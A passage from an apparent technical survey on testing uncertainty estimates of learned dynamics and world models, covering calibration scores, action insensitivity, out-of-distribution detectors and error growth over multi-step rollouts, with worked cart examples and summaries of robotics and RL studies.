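The last two apply to predicted probabilities, such as the chance that a plan succeeds. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected calibration error groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between the predicted and the actual success rate. If a model gives each of ten plans a 90% chance of success and six succeed, its calibration error is 0.3 and its Brier score is 0.33. A model that gave every plan a 60% chance would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but its predictions would not help in choosing between the plans.

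They also recommend searching for plans that the model rates too highly, running a safe selection of them, and measuring the gap between predicted and real reward. They surveyed about forty papers on using world models to train, test or guide policies, and found that almost none reported this gap. They base their conclusion on those papers, not on experiments, and acknowledge that much of their protocol is impractical on real robots. For a real robot, they suggest a smaller version with a few tasks, three to five policies of clearly different quality, and a check of whether the plans that the model rates highest succeed.

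### Claimed risk against actual risk

A model might be calibrated on average and still be wrong about the particular choices that depend on its uncertainty. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested this with game-playing agents that predict a probability distribution over their total future reward for each action. The audit is a good template for comparing predicted and actual uncertainty one action at a time, although these agents are not dynamics models and Prasad does not claim that the results carry over to such models.

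It starts by finding states where an agent claims a trade-off between risk and reward. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, while the other earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. They have the same average, but a cautious player would choose the first. For the agent's two best actions, Prasad measures the claim as

Δ = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|

W₁ is the average gap between the two distributions when we match their outcomes from worst to best, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. In this example the gap is 0.5 and the means are equal, so Δ is 0.5. If the second action always earned 1, the gap and the difference in means would both be 0.5, so Δ would be zero, and nobody would have a reason to prefer the first action.

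To test a claim, Prasad restarts the game from a saved copy of the state, forces one of the two actions, lets the agent play on, and records the total reward. Running 2,000 of these rollouts for each action gives a good estimate of the true distributions of total reward. The audit refutes a claim that is larger than the rollouts could plausibly support. It confirms a trade-off if the difference between the actions exceeds what chance alone produces between two halves of the rollouts for a single action.

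The audit covered 33 training runs with three algorithms and three simplified Atari games. It refuted between 40% and 95% of the agents' strongest claims, depending on the algorithm and game, and confirmed almost none. For one algorithm, Prasad shuffled the claims randomly among the states. The audit then refuted 81% of the strongest claims, compared with 79% before shuffling, so those agents had assigned their claims to states no better than chance.

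Such a result could also mean that the audit is broken. Prasad therefore built a simple game with known risks and ran the same audit on agents trained in it. The audit confirmed 97% of the claims, and in a version with much smaller gambles it still confirmed at least 96% of the real ones. A tester of dynamics models can similarly run the scoring code on models like A, C and D, whose correct scores are known.

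Acting on the claimed risks had mixed results. When one type of agent used its predicted distributions to choose the safer action in the states it flagged most strongly, it was right 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% when it chose the action with the higher average. In Seaquest, using the distributions was right 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the higher average. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether using the distributions would help or hurt.

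Recalibrating the claims by rescaling them also failed on the Atari games, although it made them nearly perfect on the simple game. The only rescaling that reduced the number of refuted claims on Atari shrank the strongest ones to 12–22% of their size, and the agents then asserted none of the real trade-offs. They passed the test by making no useful claims, much like the model that gives every plan a 60% chance.

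Two early versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results, and both mistakes could easily occur in a test of a dynamics model:

- Copying a simulator's state also copied its random number generator, so all the "random" repeats were identical. The games then appeared to have no randomness, and the audit concluded that every claimed risk was false. The tester has to reseed each copy.
- With only 200 rollouts per action, two samples from the same distribution often differed by more than a real effect would. A fixed threshold of 0.05 "confirmed" two-thirds of the claims, all of them noise. The tester should measure how large a difference chance produces at the sample size they are using.

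Prasad's audit also needs one change for a dynamics model, because it compares a claimed distribution with the randomness of real outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Starting from x = 0, Model C gives a standard deviation of 0.0106 for a command of 0.5 and 0.1 for a command of 3, while the true outcomes scatter by 0.01 in both cases. The audit would reject the claim that the larger command is riskier, even though that claim is a justified warning that the model has no data there. A test of epistemic uncertainty should compare the stated uncertainty with the size of the error, and use the scatter of repeated outcomes only to judge the aleatoric part.

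## Unseen actions: does the model respond to the action at all?

An uncertainty score can detect an unseen action only if the action affects the model's output. Some models learn to predict the next state almost entirely from the current one. They give nearly the same prediction, with the same low uncertainty, for every action, yet they can have almost no error on held-out data.

### How a perfect fit can ignore the action

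Suppose that a push a moves a cart by 0.1a metres from any position x between −1 and 1. The behaviour policy always pushes the cart back towards the centre, with a = −x. A model predicts the movement as γx + βa. Since a equals −x throughout the data, the model fits perfectly whenever β − γ = 0.1, and infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy that. Here are four of them, with their predictions for a rightward push of 0.5 at x = 0.5:

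| Model | γ | β | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.1 | 5 cm to the right |
| Half response | −0.05 | 0.05 | None |
| Ignores the action | −0.1 | 0 | 5 cm to the left |
| Reversed response | −0.2 | −0.1 | 15 cm to the left |

The position and the push in this query both occur in the data, but never together. All four models would get identical scores on held-out data from the same policy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, produces the half-response model if the coefficients start at zero, because it then converges to the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients.

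An ensemble does not reveal the problem. If every member starts with its coefficients at zero, each ends with γ = −β, even when the recorded movements are noisy and each member trains on its own bootstrap sample. They all predict no movement for this query, so they agree exactly but are wrong by 5 centimetres. Members that start from different random coefficients do disagree, but the amount depends on the spread of the starting values, not on the data.

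### Why recombining states and actions exposes the failure

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, make the general argument for world models trained on demonstrations by an expert:

1. The expert chooses an action a = π(s) in each state, so the data contain only pairs of the form (s, π(s)).
2. Training constrains the prediction only at those pairs. If T is the true dynamics, a model that returns T(s, π(s)) whatever action it receives has zero error on the expert's data, including held-out data.
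3. In some states, two actions that both occur somewhere in the data lead to different next states.
4. A model that ignores the action gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Testing familiar states with familiar actions in new combinations will therefore expose it.

The proof rules out only models that ignore the action completely. The half-response and reversed models do respond, so the tester has to check whether they respond correctly.

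Step 2 also implies that the data alone do not determine the right answer for a new combination. Nam and colleagues accept this, but say a model could still succeed if each part of the next state depends on only a few of the inputs. Until the cart touches the stop at the end of the track, its movement depends only on the push, so a model that had learned this could predict the effect of any familiar push from any position before the stop. At the stop, the effect also depends on the position, so the model needs examples of that combination of push and position.

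### Experiments with new goals

AnyGoal bases a benchmark on this argument, with eight new tasks built from four that researchers already use to test world models. In the block-pushing task Push-T, for example, the expert nearly always moves the pusher towards the block when the two are far apart. In the new task Avoid-T, the pusher must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must push the block onto the target in the opposite orientation.

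The physics stays the same, and the models train only on the original tasks. Nam and colleagues checked that each group of state variables and each action in the new tasks was familiar on its own. One of their three checks required at least 95% of the new values to fall in regions where the original data were denser than around their sparsest 1% of points. Every group passed.

They tested five world models that take camera images as input and three smaller predictors that receive the true positions and angles. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a planner reached its goal, for three of the image models and one of the predictors. The Sensorimotor World Model is a variant of LeWM that also learns to infer the action from two successive latent states.

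| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (no contact) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |

Contact made the new combinations much harder. The predictors given true states did at least as well on every new task without contact as on the original tasks, but worse on every new task with contact. This fits the condition above, since free movement depends mainly on the action, while the effect of pushing a block also depends on where contact is made.

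LeWM's failure on Avoid-T is harder to interpret, because its image encoder or the planner's use of distances in its latent state may have contributed as much as insensitivity to actions. The predictor given true states learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded every time, so the data were good enough for this task. LeWM's one-step prediction error on Avoid-T was also only 1.4 times its error on Push-T.

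Ratios of errors can also exaggerate the differences between models. On Cube-Diagonal, where a robot arm grips a cube by opposite edges, the one-step error of one predictor with true states rose from 0.000056 on the original task to about 0.053, a ratio of 940. Another predictor's error fell from 0.052 to about 0.030, a ratio of 0.58. Despite these very different ratios, the two errors on the new task differ by less than a factor of two. A tester should therefore report the absolute errors as well.

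Nam and colleagues tested for insensitivity directly by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measuring the average change in the model's internal representation. The change was smaller where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, such as far from the block in Push-T. This is consistent with their argument, but they did not compare the change in the representation with how much the true outcome changed. They also did not score any uncertainty estimates, so a tester would have to add those.

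### When safe data hide the effect of steering

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, studied how insensitivity affects detectors of unfamiliar queries. They simulated a car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second around a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.4 metres and can control only its rate of turn. They trained DreamerV3 on overhead images from collision-free runs with expert and random steering.

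The recorded positions were densest near the obstacle, but the steering varied little when the car was close to the obstacle and facing it. A car in that position avoids a collision only by turning away, and crashes were left out of the data, so most of the recorded steering turned away even though some of it had been chosen at random. A tester who checked only the states would have wrongly called this area well covered.

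In the true system, steering has the same effect on heading everywhere. Switching from full left to full right changes the heading after one 0.05-second step by about 7 degrees. Yu and colleagues compared how far a change in steering moved the model's predicted latent state with how far it moved the encoding of the true next image. Near the obstacle, the model underestimated the effect even for small changes, and the gap widened as the changes grew.

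They then checked whether three detectors noticed. For each, they set a cut-off that accepts about 90% of familiar queries:

- The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the predicted next state to those predicted for the training data. Its average score stayed below the cut-off however much the steering changed, because the predictions hardly moved.
- The ensemble's disagreement rose on average, but in some states it fell as the steering moved further from the recorded value. Its ten members had learned to imitate the finished world model, so they could all agree on a copy of its mistake.
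- The flow-matching detector transforms the predicted state into something close to Gaussian noise and flags results far from the centre. It also receives the steering command directly. It responded most, but still accepted some dangerous commands.

A short calculation shows when a detector that looks only at the predicted state must fail. Let d be the distance between the new control and a recorded one. Suppose the true next state moves by at least m·d and the predicted one by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. The detector's score rises by at most K for each unit that the prediction moves, and the recorded control's score lies γ below the cut-off. If the model's error at the recorded control is ε₀, its error at the new one is at least (m − L)d − ε₀, while the score rises by at most K·L·d. So the detector accepts the query, although the error exceeds E, whenever

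(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(K·L)

provided the bounds on m and L still hold at that distance. With m = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, γ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.04, for instance, the detector accepts every control between 0.55 and 1 unit away, despite errors above 0.4. A less responsive model makes this range wider at both ends.

### Training the model to respond

The remedy of Yu and colleagues is an extra term in the training loss:

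max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂u‖²)

Here F is the predicted next latent state, u is the control and g is a target, set to 8 for the car. The term penalises a model whose prediction changes too little when the control changes slightly. It applies only to the best-supported part of the training data, which for the car is the 30% of transitions closest to their neighbours in the latent space.

The penalty is computed without recorded outcomes for unseen actions, so it gives the model no information about what those outcomes are. In the cart example, the reversed model would incur the same penalty as the correct one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee accurate predictions. They aim to keep the model's predictions for unseen actions from resembling those for familiar actions, so that a detector has a chance of flagging them.

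To test this, they let a controller choose commands at random and used each detector to replace the ones it rejected. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision, over 200 runs with the simulated car and 50 with a real four-legged robot:

| System and detector | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Car, nearest neighbour | 60 | 80 |
| Car, flow matching | 91 | 96 |
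| Car, ensemble | 38 | 44 |
| Robot, nearest neighbour | 24 | 38 |
| Robot, flow matching | 90 | 100 |
| Robot, ensemble | 15 | 75 |

All six comparisons favour the penalty, but some differences are small for the number of runs. With the ensemble on the car, the result with the penalty is only about 1.2 standard errors better. With flow matching on the robot, the penalty raises the number of safe runs from 45 to 50, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The robot's ensemble figures cannot be exact, because 15% and 75% of 50 are not whole numbers.

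In another test, a simulated robot arm pulled out the middle block of a stack. When the policy and the safety filter both learned inside the world model, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% over 1,000 runs. But unfinished attempts rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the success rate rose only from 86.9% to 90%. Setting g to 12 instead of 8 raised failures to 12.8%, slightly more than with ordinary training. For the car, the method lengthened training by about a fifth.

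A less direct remedy is to train the model to work out the action from successive states, as the Sensorimotor World Model does. Yu and colleagues tried two versions of this on the car with the nearest-neighbour detector. One raised the share of safe runs from 60% to 62%, and the other lowered it to 49.5%.

These results measure safety, not how well uncertainty tracks error for unseen actions, which a four-cell test would still have to establish.

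### Two checks before scoring uncertainty

**Branching.** The tester restores one starting state several times, applies a different action each time, and records the true next states. The model predicts the same branches. For each pair of actions, let Δ_true be the difference between the true next states and Δ_pred the difference between the predicted ones, after rescaling the state variables. A useful summary is

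b = Σ (Δ_pred · Δ_true) / Σ ‖Δ_true‖²

A correct model has b = 1. If b is 0, the predictions do not follow the true effect of the action, and if b is negative, they tend to change in the opposite direction. An error that is the same for every action cancels out of the differences, so b measures only the model's response to the action.

In a noisy simulator, using the same random numbers for both branches of a pair removes much of the noise from their difference. Each new pair needs new random numbers. On a real system, the tester can return to nearly the same state and average several repeats.

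The branches must be long enough for the action to have an effect. In Yu and colleagues' car simulation, steering changes only the heading in the first step and does not affect position until the second. A tester who compared positions after one step would find no effect of steering, even in the true system.

**Shuffling.** The tester takes held-out transitions, swaps their actions at random, and measures the error against the recorded next states. If the model uses the action, the error should rise, because the recorded outcome belongs to a different action. If it ignores the action, the error stays the same. This check needs no simulator or new data. (The section on images and video gives a measured ratio for one video model.)

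For the four cart models, with noise of 1 centimetre in the recorded movement and positions spread evenly along the track, the checks give:

| Model | Mean squared error after shuffling, relative to before | Branching score b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 1 |
| Half response | 18 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the action | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed response | 68 | −1 |

Shuffling detects the model that ignores the action, but it gives the reversed model exactly the same score as the correct one. It can also make a good model look bad if the recorded actions are so alike that swapping them changes little. Branching distinguishes all four models.

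Both checks should start with familiar actions, because a good model should respond to those. A weak response to unseen actions is not always a fault. Model C in the scoring example predicts no movement for any command outside its training region, so its b is 0 there, but its wide uncertainty is a justified warning. A poor response is dangerous when the model's uncertainty is low.

If the model produces only video, the tester can check whether the requested action appears in it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, by having them generate 400 clips of eight kinds of manoeuvre. A separate network then identified the manoeuvre in each clip. The identified manoeuvre matched the requested one in 33% of Vista's clips and 54% of Epona's, while guessing would give 12.5%. Vista nevertheless scored better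 than Epona on a standard measure of how realistic the video looks.

Vista and Epona both do significantly better than chance, which is the criterion Oefinger and colleagues set. That criterion is lenient, and only 8% of Vista's clips and 28% of Epona's ended within 3 metres of the requested end point.

### A fault tied to one action

A model can respond well to most actions and badly to one, and an average over all actions may hide this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a fault that affects only one action in its tests of anomaly detectors. The test uses LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft with three engines. From step 166 of a 500-step episode, the fault multiplies each change in the spacecraft's state by up to 2.5, but only on steps when the agent fires the main engine.

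This is a change to the system under a familiar action, not an unseen action. Most of the detectors also score what has already happened, unlike the uncertainty estimates that a planner uses. The best of the eight, PEDM, samples possible next states from an ensemble of dynamics models and measures how far the actual next state is from the nearest sample.

When the fault applied under every action, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 for telling faulty flights from normal ones at the same time steps. When the fault applied only under the main-engine action, the AUROC fell to 0.636, and no other detector did better. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's alarm at the highest score in normal validation data, and it did not go off in any of the 20 episodes with this fault.

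Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the fault affects only a share p of these steps and the rest look normal, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.5 + p/2. With the main engine firing 27% of the time, that would be about 0.64. This is only a rough guide, because earlier faults also change the later flight path. A tester should calculate error and uncertainty separately for each action, or for each band of a continuous action, and label as anomalous only the queries that the faulty action affects.

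### The action-coverage gap

Oefinger and colleagues call the wider problem the action-coverage gap. Developers increasingly use world models to judge whether a driving policy is safe. The model learned from the actions of human drivers, but the policy under test may choose actions that those drivers rarely or never took. When it does, the safety assessment depends on predictions that nobody has checked.

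They compare this to off-policy evaluation, which judges a new policy from data that another policy collected. Suppose human drivers brake hard in one of every 1,000 situations of a certain kind, while the new policy always does. Of 100,000 recorded situations, only about 100 show what happens when a car follows the new policy, and none would if the drivers had never braked hard.

Oefinger and colleagues conclude that the model's estimates hold only where the two policies overlap. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what evidence to accept, but the model may still be right outside the overlap, as the predictors with true states were on Avoid-T. Oefinger and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment used ordinary manoeuvres such as curves, starts and stops. A test would require unusual actions whose true outcomes are known.

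### What varied actions buy and cost

Even slight variation in the training actions can separate the action's effect from the state's. Suppose the cart's behaviour policy adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each push. With 1,000 records and 1 centimetre of noise in the movement, the standard error of β is 0.01 / (0.1 × √1,000), or about 0.003. This is 3% of the true value, so the fit rules out the other three models. If the added amount had a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error would be 32% of the true value.

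Small variations around the usual action show only how the system responds near that action, so they would not reveal that the wheels slip under a much harder push. Random actions that change at every step also tend to cancel out. The sum of ten independent pushes, each drawn uniformly from −2 to 2 newtons, has a standard deviation of about 3.7 newtons, while ten full pushes in the same direction add up to 20. Holding each random push for several steps gives better coverage of sustained pushes like these.

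Purely random behaviour may also miss the states that matter. A pusher that moves at random will seldom push the block usefully, so its data would contain few examples of the contact that caused most trouble in AnyGoal. One solution is to follow the expert for a while, take a few random actions, and then return to the expert. Another is to mix data from several policies, but Nam and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell whether the mixture covers enough.

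The main problem with collecting unseen actions is safety. The car data of Yu and colleagues included random steering but no crashes, so it lacked the dangerous choices near the obstacle. Crashes are easy to include in a simulator, but on a real robot each one can damage equipment or injure someone.

Adding varied actions also enlarges the training region, so the tester has to update its boundary. If the new data include every action the system can perform, the tester has to hold out one range of actions for the test and can add it only when training the final model. That model then needs its own checks.

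## Unfamiliar starting states: following predictions over many steps

A planner chains many predictions together, and an error in one step can grow or shrink along the chain. Suppose that the model's one-step error is at most ε from any true state along the path, and that one step of the model multiplies the gap between two states by at most L. The error after k steps is then at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

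If ε is 1 millimetre, the limit after 50 steps is about 1 centimetre for L = 0.9, 5 centimetres for L = 1 and more than a metre for L = 1.1. Two models with the same one-step score can therefore have rollout errors that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

A rollout can also start inside the training region and leave it, as when ten familiar pushes in a row bring the cart to an unfamiliar speed. If a rollout starts outside the region, its predicted states may move back inside when the real system has not.

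Suppose the policy always pushes the cart towards the centre of the track, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. The training data cover positions up to 1 metre. Beyond 1.5 metres there is deep sand, in which the cart can't move at all. A model that has learned only from the clear track predicts a steady return from anywhere. We also suppose that ensemble disagreement is 10 centimetres at the 2-metre mark and falls evenly to zero at the 1-metre border. For a cart that starts at 2 metres, the rollout looks like this:

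| Step | True position | Predicted position | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m | 2 m | 0 | 10 cm |
| 3 | 2 m | 1.46 m | 54 cm | 4.6 cm |
| 7 | 2 m | 0.96 m | 104 cm | 0 |
| 20 | 2 m | 0.24 m | 176 cm | 0 |

From step 7 onwards, each prediction would be correct for a cart at the predicted position, but the real cart is still in the sand. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step from the predicted position, not whether the cart is there.

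### What to record and which actions to use

At every step of a rollout, the tester should record:

- the true state, the predicted state and the error between them, after rescaling the variables
- the model's uncertainty for the predicted state and the next action
- the error of a fresh one-step prediction from the true state
- whether the true state and the predicted state each lie inside the training region

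The last item identifies false returns, in which the predicted state is inside the training region but the true state is outside it. The fresh one-step prediction shows whether the model is still failing at the true state. In the sand, the one-step error stays at 20 centimetres throughout.

The actions can come from a fixed sequence or from a policy that reacts to each new state. A fixed sequence is simpler because the model and the real system receive the same pushes, so any difference between them comes from the model. A reacting policy better matches how agents train inside a world model. It chooses each push based on the latest predicted state, and the tester then replays the saved pushes in a simulator from the same starting state. If the policy reacted separately to the real cart, it would choose different pushes there, and the gap between the two paths would no longer measure only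 the model's error.

Reacting policies complicate the results. A good policy usually steers towards familiar states, so a predicted rollout may return to the training region even if the model is accurate. Replaying such a policy's pushes also removes the feedback that keeps many systems stable. A running robot that receives commands meant for a slightly different posture may soon fall over, and the error then grows quickly even for a very good model.

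The tester can see how much of the error comes from this instability by running the simulator twice with the same actions, from two very slightly different starting states. If these runs separate as fast as the prediction separates from the truth, the growing error is weak evidence against the model. Running the whole test with both kinds of action is worthwhile.

### Errors that grow in every rollout

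Error and uncertainty both tend to rise with the number of steps, which can make them look related when they are not. Suppose that at step k each equals k plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. Across 50 steps their correlation is 0.89, although they are unrelated at any single step. The step number alone would correlate with error more strongly, at 0.94.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* shows how badly this drift can distort a comparison. It tested fifteen detectors of faults in the behaviour of trained agents. When the researchers compared the later part of an episode with the earlier part, eight detectors reported a fault in episodes that had none. In earlier work on a simulated lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues found that one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once they removed the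 drift.

The remedy is to pair each faulty episode with a clean one that has the same random seed and compare their scores at the same time step. If a fault begins at step 167, the faulty episode's score at step 300 is compared only with the clean episode's at step 300. In a pilot without this matching, giving one type of detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matching and ten separately trained policies per task, the gain was 0.01.

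The paper's own detector compares how likely each transition is forwards and backwards in time. A version that used only the forward direction did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so the paper recommends that version. Calibrating the scores separately at each time step helped more, shortening the delay before an alarm by about 16 steps.

As recommended in the scoring section, testers should compare, at the same step, rollouts that start inside the training region with those that start outside it, using the same fixed actions and random numbers where possible. They should also calculate the correlation between uncertainty and error separately at each step, and report how well the step number alone predicts error.

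Two rollouts compared at the same time step can still differ in other ways. Mittag and colleagues point out that a faulty episode and its clean partner diverge after the fault begins, so the comparison includes all the fault's later consequences. Likewise, by step 30, rollouts that began inside and outside the training region may be in quite different states, one of which may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the training data.

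### Uncertainty that fades while the error grows

The pattern in the sand example also appears in the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a widely used type of world model and the design behind the Dreamer family of agents. An RSSM compresses camera images into a latent state with two parts, a memory of what has happened so far and a random part that represents uncertainty. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested one version with continuous random variables and one with categorical ones.

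They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task, they trained models from five random seeds, each for a million steps. Alongside each model, they trained five small networks to predict its next latent state, and measured how much these networks disagreed using the pairwise divergence described in the section on uncertainty measures.

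To choose starting states, they ran 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random states for each trained model. The ten states with the lowest disagreement became the inside starts, and the ten with the highest became the outside starts. They then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each start, which gives 500 per task for each group.

The researchers ran two kinds of rollout for each group. In the first, the model received a new camera image at every step and used it to correct its latent state. In the second, it received no images and continued from its own predictions, as it does when an agent trains on imagined experience. In both, the policy chose actions based on the latent state. To measure error, the researchers trained a decoder to estimate the robot's physical state from the latent state, replayed the same actions in the simulator, and took the average absolute difference between the decoded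 and simulated body positions.

When the model received new images, its predictions from starting states inside the training region stayed accurate. From states outside the region, the error was large at first and fell as the images corrected the latent state. Without new images, errors built up in both groups, but the model's uncertainty stayed low and steady from the inside states. From the outside states, uncertainty began high and quickly fell to the same level, while the predictions remained wrong.

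Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor in the latent space, a region that predictions move towards. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows for the typical movement at each point. A rollout that started outside the training region joined the familiar states and followed their main direction of movement. The researchers also made this kind of plot for an ensemble that predicts a simulated cheetah's physical state directly. With that ensemble, the rollout that started outside became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

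The model's reward predictions were also too high in rollouts without images. The familiar states come largely from a trained agent that performs well, so a rollout that drifts towards them will predict good performance. An agent that trains on such rollouts could learn that a bad situation soon improves on its own.

There are several limits to this evidence:

- The researchers selected the outside states by disagreement, the same measure they were testing. This is the circularity described in the section on declaring the training region.
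- Selecting the most extreme scores makes a later fall likely in any case. If a score has a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next, a state picked for being 3 standard deviations above average will on average be only 0.3 above it ten steps later, with no attractor involved.
- Some outside states came from the model's own imagined rollouts, and may not match any state that the robot could really be in.
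- The error depends on a decoder that the researchers themselves describe as having limited accuracy.
- The pictures show selected rollouts from the best training run for each task. Berger and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative and do not treat it as definitive.

The results from the inside starts are therefore more convincing. The researchers chose those states for their low disagreement, so the selection effect would make uncertainty rise over time, but uncertainty stayed flat while the error grew. The growth in error could still partly reflect the instability of replayed actions, which the two-run check would measure.

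A simple improvement is to use a running maximum or total of the uncertainty instead of only the latest value. In the sand example, the warning of 10 centimetres at step 0 would then last for the whole rollout. This wouldn't help with the inside starts, which produced no warning at any step.

### Studies in which disagreement rises with error

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) reached a more favourable result with RWM-U in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. The model predicts a robot's measured motion, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of a latent state learned from images. One recurrent network summarises the last 32 time steps, and five separate output networks each predict the next observation.

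One study trained a dynamics model on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and ran long rollouts in which each prediction became the next input. The disagreement among the model's predictions for the same step rose along with the error. The study then trained control policies on 100-step rollouts, subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the reward at each step. With a small penalty, the policies exploited the model's errors, and with a large one they became too cautious. Policies trained with this method worked on the real ANYmal D and on a humanoid, the Unitree G1.

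Disagreement and error both rise with time, so the match between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The rollouts also started from recorded motion, so they test familiar starting states. The five output networks share one recurrent network and can therefore share its errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* offers firmer support, because disagreement and error were still correlated there when compared at the same rollout depth.

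Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used disagreement in a similar model to set the length of training rollouts. They first trained without a limit on disagreement and noted its typical level at the second predicted step. They then stopped each batch of rollouts once its average disagreement passed this level, but never before four steps or after 32. The rollouts grew longer as the model improved. This method reached the accuracy of a model that always trained on 32 steps, using 72% fewer prediction steps.

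In a further experiment, the researchers recorded the rollout lengths the method had chosen, then trained new models with the same lengths but no uncertainty measure. The new models were equally accurate, to within the variation between seeds, so the benefit came from training on short rollouts first and longer ones later. Disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule, but the experiment does not show that it identified the bad rollouts.

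Zymla and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' penalty experiment in simulation. As the penalty increased, the gap between the model's predicted reward and the reward in the simulator shrank. This is better evidence that disagreement is useful, because it suggests disagreement was higher where the model overestimated the reward.

In their last test, they ran the published RWM-U model on their own recordings of the same type of robot. Its error was about as large as that from always predicting the average observation, and they checked that mismatched inputs were not the cause. They report the model's error but not its disagreement, so we don't know whether the disagreement would have warned of the failure.

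*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, complicates the idea that latent states are the problem. Its agents build on DreamerV3, which contains an RSSM like the ones in *Biased Dreams*, and add five small networks to measure disagreement. Disagreement rose steadily with rollout depth on all four groups of tasks, which ranged from driving to Atari games.

The agent uses a separate limit for each depth because disagreement rises with depth, and this worked better than one limit for all depths. A predicted state counts as risky if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth, and the agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky. The limits keep changing as the agent trains. The section on thresholds explains what can go wrong when a policy changes after calibration.

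The complete method raised the average score on six control tasks from 457 to 608. In a driving simulator, the agent travelled 502 metres instead of 391, but its crash intensity was 25% higher, roughly in proportion to the distance. Discarding risky rollouts helped even without the method's other part, a reward for exploring uncertain states. However, Liu and colleagues judge the method by the agent's performance and do not compare disagreement with the true error of each rollout.

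The exploration reward may explain why disagreement rises in their study but not in that of Berger and colleagues. An agent that earns a bonus for disagreement will choose actions that lead to more of it, in both imagined and real rollouts. The policies in *Biased Dreams* had no such bonus and took the actions they rated highest. The small networks were also trained to predict different things, the encoding of the next image in one study and the next latent state in the other.

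### Physical variables or latent states

*Biased Dreams* compares a latent model trained on images with an ensemble trained on physical variables, so two things change at once. The difference could come from the latent state or from the images. A better experiment would separate them by training four models on the same simulated transitions:

| Input | Predicts physical variables | Predicts a latent state |
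|---|---|---|
| True physical state | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Camera images | Model 3 | Model 4 |

The tester would remove part of the state space from the data before training, and use the same starting states, fixed actions and ensemble size for all four models. If uncertainty fades too early only in Models 2 and 4, the likely cause is the latent state. If it fades too early only in Models 3 and 4, the likely cause is the images. If it fades too early only in Model 4, the likely cause is the combination of the two.

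The experiment could also replace the pictures of attractors with a number. The tester starts two rollouts from different states with the same actions, and after k steps divides the distance between the predicted states by the distance between the true ones:

r_k = ‖ŝ_k − ŝ′_k‖ / ‖s_k − s′_k‖

The true states are s and s′, and the predicted states are ŝ and ŝ′. A latent model's predictions must first be decoded into physical variables. If the model is accurate, r_k stays close to 1 even if the true system brings the two states together. In the sand example, two carts that start 20 centimetres apart stay that far apart, but the model predicts that they will be 2.4 centimetres apart after 20 steps, so r_20 is 0.12.

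Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) made part of this comparison in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They trained three latent models on both physical states and images, then measured *latent rollout consistency*. This metric compares the latent state a model predicts after H steps, given the first observation and the recorded actions, with the latent state it encodes from the system's actual observations. The score is the R² between the two, the share of variation in the encoded states that the predictions account for, and a perfect model scores 100%.

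They tested each model on 1,000 episodes of random actions. For a pole on a cart, the scores after ten steps were:

| Model | Physical state as input | Camera images as input |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% |

With physical states as input, LeWM still scored 99.9% after 30 steps, so predicting in a latent state does not by itself make a rollout go wrong. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 fell to 82% and 83%. Every model did worse with images, partly because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. Giving the image models the true speeds raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score from 30% to 81% but lowered DreamerV3's from 64% to 38%.

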